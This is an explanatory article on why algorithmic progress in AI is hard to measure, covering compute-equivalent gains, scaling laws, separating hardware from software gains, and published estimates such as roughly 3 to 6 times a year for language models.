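# Algorithmic progress in AI: why it is hard to measure and what drives it

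## What does "algorithmic progress" mean, and in what unit is it measured?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods that lets developers bring a model to a given level of ability with less computation. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. At 3 times a year, reaching the same ability takes a third as much computation this January as it did last January. Published central estimates for language models range from about 3 to over 16 times a year. Forecasters use the figure to help estimate how soon a leading company could reach some future capability, and how long it will take until much smaller organisations can afford the same one. The name is a little misleading because the measured figure also includes gains from better training data.

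OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, in December 2024. Progress of 10 times a year would multiply to a factor of about a million over that period. Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that hard to believe because the two models look so alike. Sebastian Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, also has the impression that the basic structure changed little. Both models are Transformers, the neural-network design that has dominated language modelling since 2017. DeepSeek-V3 encodes the position of words differently, uses a newer attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to earlier ones), and splits many of its layers into 256 "experts", of which only 9 work on any given piece of text. These changes are real, but they seem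 too small to explain a million-fold gain. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), pre-training took under two months on 2,048 chips. If the gain really were a million-fold, the methods of 2019 would have needed about 150,000 years on the same chips.

### Compute, parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, developers set these numbers by feeding the model text and having it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training follows and consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, of which pre-training took 2.664 million and post-training about 5,000. The rest went into teaching the model to handle longer texts.

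Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in all this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the shortcut that nearly everyone uses:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives approximately 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is rough, partly because papers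 differ in which parameters they count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, while *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) keeps separate totals with and without them.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

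L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the error from training on only D tokens. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to actual training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each error shrinks as N or D grows. A formula like this is called a scaling law.

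The exponents are small, so even a modest fall in loss corresponds to an enormous increase in compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times more compute, allocated well, lowers it by about 11%. On the same curve, a million times more compute would only halve the loss. Small errors also grow when loss is converted into compute, with a 1% error in the loss becoming an error of roughly 20% in the compute.

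The curve also differs between experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found an exponent of 0.093 in their own runs, after subtracting the irreducible loss. They cite 0.154 for Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Because of such differences, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local fit to one experimental regime.

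### The compute-equivalent gain

Loss, exam scores and coding tests come in different units, and ten points on one test have no fixed relation to ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed compute as the common currency. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Train a model with the old method on an amount of compute C, and record its performance.
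2. Train a model with the new method on the same C, and record its (higher) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, the old method's results form a rising curve. The new method shifts that curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain.

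Suppose the gain is 3 and a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model. The model is as good as one trained with the old method on 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This product of actual compute and gain is called effective compute. Alternatively, the developer could match the old method's performance at 10^24 FLOP using about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the next year brings another threefold gain that multiplies with the first, and the developer also uses four times as much compute, effective compute rises twelvefold to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a factor of 4 from the additional compute and a factor of 3 from the new gain.

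A single number like 3 is enough only if the two curves are parallel, which they need not be. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method on C/f(C) matches the old method on C. For some inventions, f grows with C. Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that people use two measures interchangeably: how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match the models of 2024, and how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match the models of 2020. Because f can vary with C, the two may differ, and probably differ more the further apart the years are.

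It is not clear that GPT-2's methods could match DeepSeek-V3 with any amount of compute. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages linked on Reddit, a collection that *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts at only about 9 billion tokens. If D is held at 9 billion in the scaling law, the term B/D^β is fixed, and no number of extra parameters brings the loss below E + B/D^β. The compute-equivalent gain would then be infinite for any model with a lower loss than that. The definition avoids this by assuming that the old method can have as much text of the old kind as it can use. This assumption is harmless when the methods are one year apart, but it is a big assumption when they are six years apart.

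### A residual, like productivity

Researchers infer algorithmic progress rather than observing it directly. They take the total rise in capability, subtract what the additional compute would have achieved on its own, and credit the remainder to better methods. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way in growth accounting, by subtracting the growth that more labour and capital can explain from the total growth of output. The remainder includes new technology, but also improvements in schooling if nobody measured them, and errors in the capital statistics.

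The AI remainder is also a mix. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to calling it "algorithmic" because he thinks most of it comes from better data. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho largely agrees, attributing the implausible figure of a million partly to data and partly to a few designs whose advantage grows with scale.

Errors in the compute figures end up in the remainder too. If a database lists 10^24 FLOP for a run that really took 2 × 10^24, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. Sometimes compute is undercounted by convention more than by mistake. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and analysts normally count only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That counts as a gain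 of more than 30 times, even though the student could not exist without first training the teacher. Ho also notes that effective compute stops making sense here. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing ability, but it does not let a developer with the teacher's compute budget go beyond the teacher.

DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 models into DeepSeek-V3 during post-training. The published total for V3 covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs.

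*Software progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, whatever the cause. Most papers call this algorithmic progress. One part of it is improvement of the *training recipe*, which is the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the training settings, without the data. This is algorithmic progress in the narrow sense. Another part is *data improvements*, which are gains from training text that is more plentiful, better filtered, better aimed at the tasks in question, or written by other models. Patel and Han could separate the effects of recipe and data because they trained models themselves, using every combination of several years' recipes and several years' data collections. A study of released models has much less evidence for separating them, because each model comes with one recipe and one set of data.

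### What a training-efficiency figure leaves out

Some of the most useful inventions barely register in this unit. As models and computer clusters grow, training tends to break because the signals that adjust the parameters become far too large or shrink to almost zero, or because the chips run out of memory. Patel and Han think work on model design helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, more than by saving operations. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about RMSNorm, a way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a workable range, which saves few operations but makes training more dependable. DeepSeek reports that V3's pre-training never suffered an unrecoverable jump in loss and never had to go back to an earlier save. A compute-equivalent gain compares only runs that finished. If the old recipe fails at 10^25 FLOP, the gain can't be calculated at that size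 because there is no value for C′, and researchers who compare the recipes at a size where both work will see almost no difference.

Counting FLOP also misses speed-ups that don't change the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and energy by moving data around a chip more efficiently during the attention step, but uses the same number of FLOP.

Algorithmic progress can also make inference, the running of a finished model for its users, more efficient. DeepSeek chose its attention mechanism largely for this purpose, because it compresses the record of earlier tokens that the model has to keep in memory while it writes. Patel and Han state that their multipliers exclude such savings. The omission is reasonable in a study of training, but it causes confusion when people compare published rates. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contains three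 estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year that seem to confirm one another, although two are for training efficiency and the third is for inference efficiency.

The unit works worst for new abilities. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning a language model on examples of people following instructions, then training it further using a model of human preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. They put the compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more. It would be odd to average these results. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with nearly everything.

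### Progress at what?

InstructGPT is an extreme case, but every figure for software progress depends on the test chosen and the score required to pass it. Ho points to work by Erdil and Besiroglu on image recognition, in which the time for the required compute to halve varied by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy they chose. The trend can also depend on the quantity measured. Loss on standard texts fell fairly steadily, while the length of text that models could handle rose slowly until around 2022 and then rapidly once FlashAttention was available.

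Loss is useful because it is smooth and available for old models, but it is always measured on a particular text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* used Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Ho told MIT's computing laboratory, CSAIL, that the method does not measure progress on tasks like coding and mathematics. Loss also doesn't help in comparing training data, because a model does better on text that resembles the data it was trained on.

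Patel and Han scored their models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe of NeoX, an open model later than GPT-2, did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks but better on loss. They suspect noise in the benchmark scores, which is plausible, but it remains unclear which recipe is more efficient. Models trained on the Pile, a data collection that includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, also scored worse than models trained on GPT-2's data, which was collected from Reddit links. OLMES questions are written in ordinary English prose, and much of the Pile doesn't prepare a model for them. The Pile might well have done better on a coding test.

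Millidge says, half as a joke, that he expects Meta's older Llama 2 to beat Alibaba's much newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 and on the changing distribution of internet spam. Nobody tests for this, and he thinks they are right not to. If he is correct, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from developers no longer spending compute on things that no benchmark rewards. Ho accepts that tuning to benchmarks makes measured progress look faster than progress on real work. He guesses that the effect is small, because some of the models' gains carry over to other tasks, but he wishes he could be more precise.

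## How are gains from hardware kept out of the estimate?

To calculate the remainder that counts as algorithmic progress, researchers need to know how much compute each run used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute for the largest language-model runs at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Part of this growth comes from better chips, and if that part were included in the remainder, hardware gains would be mistaken for better training methods.

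### What makes training compute grow

Training compute equals spending multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the largest runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, so operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.4 (5 divided by 3.5). Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from developers spending more.

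In physical terms, the same quantity is:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, t is the length of the run, and u is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is p × u.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, peak speed 1.41 times and the length of the run 1.53 times, while compute grew 4.17 times. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because Epoch AI doesn't have all of them for every model. Utilisation is the least certain factor, and Epoch AI left it out. Only 22 models had an estimate of it, and these showed a slight upward trend of 1.1 times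 a year.

The two breakdowns overlap. Renting the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, so multiplying spending by length of run would count the length twice. Operations per dollar also rise more slowly than chip speed, because faster chips cost more. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

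Training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible maximum of about 9 months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Chips and methods improve during a long run, so a developer who starts later can finish with a better model. Epoch AI assumes threefold software progress per year. If the true rate is higher, the advantage of waiting is larger and the longest sensible run is shorter.

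Operations per dollar are better documented, but they don't improve smoothly. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). The improvement was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to about 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Using the 49% average to correct a price trend from 2023 would therefore subtract a hardware gain that had not yet happened. The average is also based on purchase prices and peak speeds, so it leaves out electricity and any change in utilisation.

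### Counting operations and counting dollars

OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took two weeks to train. Epoch AI estimates that the same run would take under 2 hours on xAI's Colossus cluster. That is more than 160 times faster, but the number of operations is the same. Researchers measure training efficiency in floating-point operations (FLOP) because a better chip performs them faster or more cheaply without changing how many the method needs.

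Hardware gains are easiest to keep out of the estimate when training compute is calculated as 6ND, which requires only the size of the model and of its training text. Many developers no longer publish these figures, so analysts often estimate compute from the chips used, the training time and a guess at utilisation. If they assume 40% utilisation when the real figure was 30%, they overstate compute by a third, and this hardware error carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

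Training cost doesn't separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that training gets cheaper both because a dollar buys more compute and because a given level of performance needs less of it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that the two gains multiply, so removing the hardware gain means dividing the total by it rather than subtracting it.

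Suppose that training a model to a given level of ability cost $60 million last year and costs $10 million this year, a 6-fold drop. Suppose also that a dollar bought 5 × 10^17 operations last year and buys 7 × 10^17 this year, so hardware became 1.4 times better value. Last year's model then took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and this year's took 7 × 10^24. The ratio between them, about 4.3, is the software progress, and it equals the 6-fold drop in cost divided by the 1.4-fold gain from hardware. Quoting the 6 as algorithmic progress would overstate it by 40%.

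Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits this fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making the code run faster on the chips, and 8 from better data. On these guesses, cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, because cheaper hardware and faster code don't reduce it.

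### From inference prices to an algorithmic rate

Developers rarely publish training costs, but the price of using a model is public. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used these prices to estimate algorithmic progress in inference. The study took token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of the website Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider for each model. It multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. This gives the cost of the whole test, which is a fairer measure than the price per token because reasoning models can have a low price per token but generate many tokens.

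Next they fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The term β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score. The logit, ln(Y/(1−Y)) for a score of Y, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The main result uses only models on the price frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to technology. The only seller of a closed model can charge well above cost and then cut its price when a rival appears. Gundlach and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running the chips. Finally, they divided by 1.43, the factor they used for the yearly fall in hardware prices.

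| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Mock AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the price frontier | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models on the frontier | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, divided by the hardware factor | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open-weight models, divided by the hardware factor | 0.85× | 1.9× |

The third row is the source of the widely quoted "about 3 times a year". The hardware factor is open to question. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30% a year, but according to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by 30%, which would make the factor 1.3 and the result about 3.5. With Epoch AI's newer factor of 1.49, the result is about 3.1. These differences are small compared with the 90% interval for the science benchmark, which runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

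The choice of models matters far more. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell more slowly than hardware prices alone would predict, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of models outside the frontier had different aims, such as speed or other abilities. That is plausible, and the frontier is the right place to measure what is technically possible, but the estimate of 3 then applies only to the best models for each price on one test. It also doesn't show the big differences between levels of ability. Before any correction for hardware or competition, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest.

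### Why cheaper inference is not cheaper training

The cost of running a trained model depends on N, its number of active parameters, and hardly at all on D, the amount of text it was trained on. A developer can train a smaller model on far more text than would be efficient for training alone ("overtraining") and get the same ability at a lower running cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute takes roughly ten to a hundred times more training compute. The price of a given score could fall tenfold this way even as the compute needed to train for it rose.

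Distillation has a similar effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main explanation for the rate of 3 times a year, because the biggest models keep improving and the small ones trained on their outputs improve with them. Training efficiency can also improve faster than inference efficiency. If better filtering lets a developer train a model of the same size on half the text, training compute halves but inference compute per token stays the same.

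Inference efficiency matters in Tadepalli's model of automated AI research because it determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. He gives the 3.2 from *The Price of Progress* half the weight in his average and divides the other half equally among three training-side estimates. One of these, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is equivalent to about 2.7 times a year, and he concludes from the closeness of the two numbers that the measurements agree. He also names distillation and overtraining among the reasons why raw price falls are so large. Neither correction in *The Price of Progress* removes their effects, since developers distil and overtrain open models too. Pooling the figures may be a reasonable stopgap when data are this scarce, but their closeness is weak evidence for either one.

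### Borderline cases

Some improvements don't belong clearly to hardware or to software. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, FlashAttention made certain training setups up to 3 times faster without changing the number of operations required. It raises utilisation, the u in C = n × p × u × t, so a developer can perform more operations with the same chips in the same time. An analyst who counts FLOP records more compute and no algorithmic gain, while one who counts dollars sees costs fall with no change in chip prices and credits software.

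Either method works if the analyst uses it consistently, but mixing them can count the same gain twice. Suppose a company reaches 60% utilisation, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up. Its engineers then rewrite the code and get back to 60%. They could fairly call this a gain of 1.5 times. But if a forecaster multiplies that 1.5 by the growth in compute, which already reflects the restored 60%, the forecast double-counts the engineers' improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some company estimates may contain this error. Utilisation also can't exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can improve by at most 2.5 times on the same chips.

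Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers in fewer bits, so a chip can process more of them per second. It needs both chips that support the shorter formats and training methods that tolerate the rounding. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an 8-fold improvement to lower-precision formats, compared with a 12-fold improvement over ten years from hardware efficiency. A FLOP count treats an 8-bit multiplication as one operation, the same as a 16-bit one, so the switch to lower precision shows up as more compute.

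Price-based estimates can also count the same gain as software progress. Epoch AI gets its figure of 49% a year by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so running twice as fast at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. In *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), Our World in Data fixes the precision at 32 bits and warns that real AI training may run faster than its chart shows. Dividing a price trend by either series leaves the gain from lower precision in the remainder, where it looks like algorithmic progress.

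Parallel training systems, the software that splits one run across thousands of chips, contribute to measured growth in compute because without them developers could buy the chips but not use them together. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) estimated that moving data between and within chips would limit runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 40 times Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Processing much more text between parameter updates might raise that limit. If engineers manage that, the result will count as growth in compute, although much of the work will have been in software.

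The hardest cases are architectures that succeeded partly because they suit the chips. The LSTM, the main design for language before the Transformer, processes text one token at a time. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which keeps thousands of parallel circuits busy. Comparing the two at equal FLOP leaves out this advantage, so it understates how much the Transformer helped in practice. For mixture-of-experts models, the same kind of comparison can overstate the gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that these models have routing and communication overhead, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

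Chip designers have adapted their products to Transformers. When a gain needs both the model design and the chip, there is no natural way to divide it between them, but the usual method of dividing out a hardware factor assumes there is.

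## How is the rate estimated from models already released?

To estimate algorithmic progress from released models, researchers need to know how much compute went into each model, how capable it is, and when it came out. They can then pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it over the years, and measure how quickly the compute used to reach it fell. Or they can fit a single equation to all the models, with ability depending on both compute and date, and get the rate of progress from the part that depends on the date.

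### First attempts, on image recognition

Researchers tried both approaches on image recognition before they turned to language. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown set out to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. Their target was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. They trained newer designs from scratch, mostly with open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to reach the target. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass, or 44 times less compute in total. Over those seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7 times a year.

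The 44-fold gain depends partly on choices that have little to do with progress. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' adjustments shrink more smoothly during training. This often made the networks look 2 to 4 times more efficient at reaching the target, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy.

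Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had a more basic objection, which was that the measured gain depends on the target chosen. An early design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the gain from better methods looks small. It might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. They instead fitted an equation to 124 image models at the scale their developers had originally used. In the equation, accuracy rises with effective compute and effective data, which can both grow from year to year even if the physical amounts stay the same. They found that the compute requirement halves every nine months (a 2.5-fold reduction per year), with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time. The earlier estimate of 16 months is within that interval.

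Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement came from each cause. The answer depends on the order of the changes, because raising the compute of a 2012 design gives a different gain from raising the compute of a 2020 design. They therefore averaged each cause's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45% from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data.

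### An equation for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2024, and their study is the source of the usual figure for training, about 3 times a year. They began with the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They then replaced N (parameters) and D (training tokens) with effective amounts that grow exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

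Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If g_D were 0.7, one training token would have the same effect as about two tokens a year earlier, since e^0.7 is about 2.

With these substitutions, the error from having few parameters becomes A/N^α × e^(−α × g_N × t), so it shrinks every year even for a model of the same size. The error from limited data shrinks in the same way. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss E out of their main version because they could not estimate it precisely from their data and including it made little difference to the rate.

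Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Multiplying two exponentials adds their growth rates:

g_C = g_N + g_D

The compute needed for a fixed loss then halves every ln(2)/g_C years. In the published fit, the parameter error shrinks by 0.004 a year on a logarithmic scale and α is 0.068, so g_N is 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06. The corresponding values for data are 0.036 and 0.040, so g_D is about 0.90. Adding g_N and g_D gives a g_C of about 0.96, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.6 a year and halves every 8.7 months. The study's own median halving time is 8.4 months (a factor of 2.7 a year), with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months (factors of 6.3 to 1.8 a year).

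The evidence for the total rate of progress is much stronger than the evidence for its split between data and parameters. By these estimates, nearly all the progress came from data efficiency, which here includes better text as well as better use of the same text, but neither yearly term on its own is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation 1,000 times on random resamples of their data. When one term came out high, the other tended to come out low, but their sum was positive in about 95% of the refits. In his later essay for Epoch AI, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

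Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they tested themselves. About 231 had everything the equation needs: a loss on one of the standard texts, a publication date, a parameter count and a dataset size. To stop a paper reporting many variants of one idea from counting too heavily, they kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. Around 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times the top of that range.

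They also tried about 90 versions of the equation. For each one, they left out a model, fitted the equation to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing result. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main estimate, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 1.6 and 256 times. The main estimate's narrower interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months holds only if the chosen equation has the right form, and the data don't strongly favour that equation over the others.

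Another weakness is that developers introduced better methods and larger training runs at about the same time, so the data contain few cases of one without the other. Models also read longer passages over the years, which makes the next word easier to predict. The study roughly estimates that the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages may have been 10% to 60% of the reduction from all measured algorithmic progress.

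After publication, the economist Parker Whitfill found an error in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, fixing it changed the numbers very little. The interval now often cited for the study, 1.5 to 64 times a year, is wider than the original because the researchers recalculated it with updated data. At the upper end, the compute requirement would halve every two months. The central estimate is still about 3 times a year.

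### Where does the 22,000-fold total come from?

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate to 2014 through 2023 and found that better pre-training methods had done as much as multiplying compute by about 22,000. They started in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year.

This total doesn't match the whole period the data cover, 2012 to 2023. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 doublings, which take 9.6 years at 8 months each. Eleven years at that pace would give 16.5 doublings and a factor of about 93,000, while nine years would give about 12,000, so the published total is best read as a rounded illustration. Small differences in the halving time change the total a great deal over so many doublings. Ho and colleagues say that nothing in their data directly shows a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000.

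Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period. Combined with the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, this made effective compute about 22 billion times larger. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for nearly 60% of that increase. A Shapley calculation like the one for image recognition gives compute a larger share, attributing 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

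The range is wide because it covers different pairs of models. Better efficiency accounts for about 41% of the gain between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM (an improved version of that design) from 2016, but only 5% of the gain between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 a year later. The share probably fell because developers began to increase compute much more quickly, while methods kept improving at a fairly steady rate. When Ho and colleagues let that rate change in a single year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020, progress was always faster after the change, though usually only marginally.

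The study also estimates the value of the Transformer by allowing for a proportionally lower loss in the equation when a model is a Transformer. This gives a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI estimates that the 2022 findings by Hoffmann and colleagues on how to divide compute between parameters and text were worth another 8 to 16 months of progress. The study gives separate figures only for these two inventions, and its method is too coarse to isolate smaller ones.

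### One capability score for many benchmarks

Loss on old Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of what people now want from language models. Benchmarks are closer to that, but each one is useful only for a short time: weak models score close to zero, strong ones close to 100%, and models several years apart may have no test in common that separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Their equation is:

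score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a single difficulty and a single slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, the fit can place A and C on the same scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

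The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's regularly updated Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

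Dates and compute play no part in calculating these scores. To get from the scores to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The intercept b represents the quality of the software, meaning the capability that compute doesn't explain. They estimated the rate in four steps:

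1. Find families of models that share a training recipe and data but differ in size. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Within a family, only compute should make a difference, so the slope of its line is k. The average was 0.168.
2. For every other model with a compute estimate, subtract k × ln(compute) from its capability to get b.
3. Measure how fast b rose among the most capable models of their time. The answer was 0.297 units a year.
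4. Convert this into compute. An old recipe would need its compute multiplied by some factor X to gain 0.297 units, and since k × ln(X) = 0.297, X is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The central estimate is therefore a factor of 6 a year, about twice the 2024 figure. Without any growth in compute, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the pace of the best models. Software's share of progress is larger here than in the 2024 study, although that study measured loss on standard texts rather than capability on benchmarks.

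The estimated rate is very sensitive to k, because k appears in the denominator of an exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a rate of 4.5 and a k of 0.12 gives 12. A lower k also makes b rise faster, because less of the improvement is then credited to compute. The LLaMA 2 family, which has the highest k, gives a rate of 4 times a year (95% interval 1 to 10), LLaMA gives 5 (2 to 10), and LLaMA 3.1, which has the lowest k, gives 20 (7 to 50). Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. The combined range of 1 to 50 therefore comes largely from uncertainty about the slopes of three lines with four points each.

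The main estimate excludes distilled models as far as they could be identified. Including them made a fourth family usable, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and lowered the estimate slightly, to a factor of about 5 a year. Another version followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, which tracks the most efficient developers instead of those with the best products. This raised the estimate to a factor of 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

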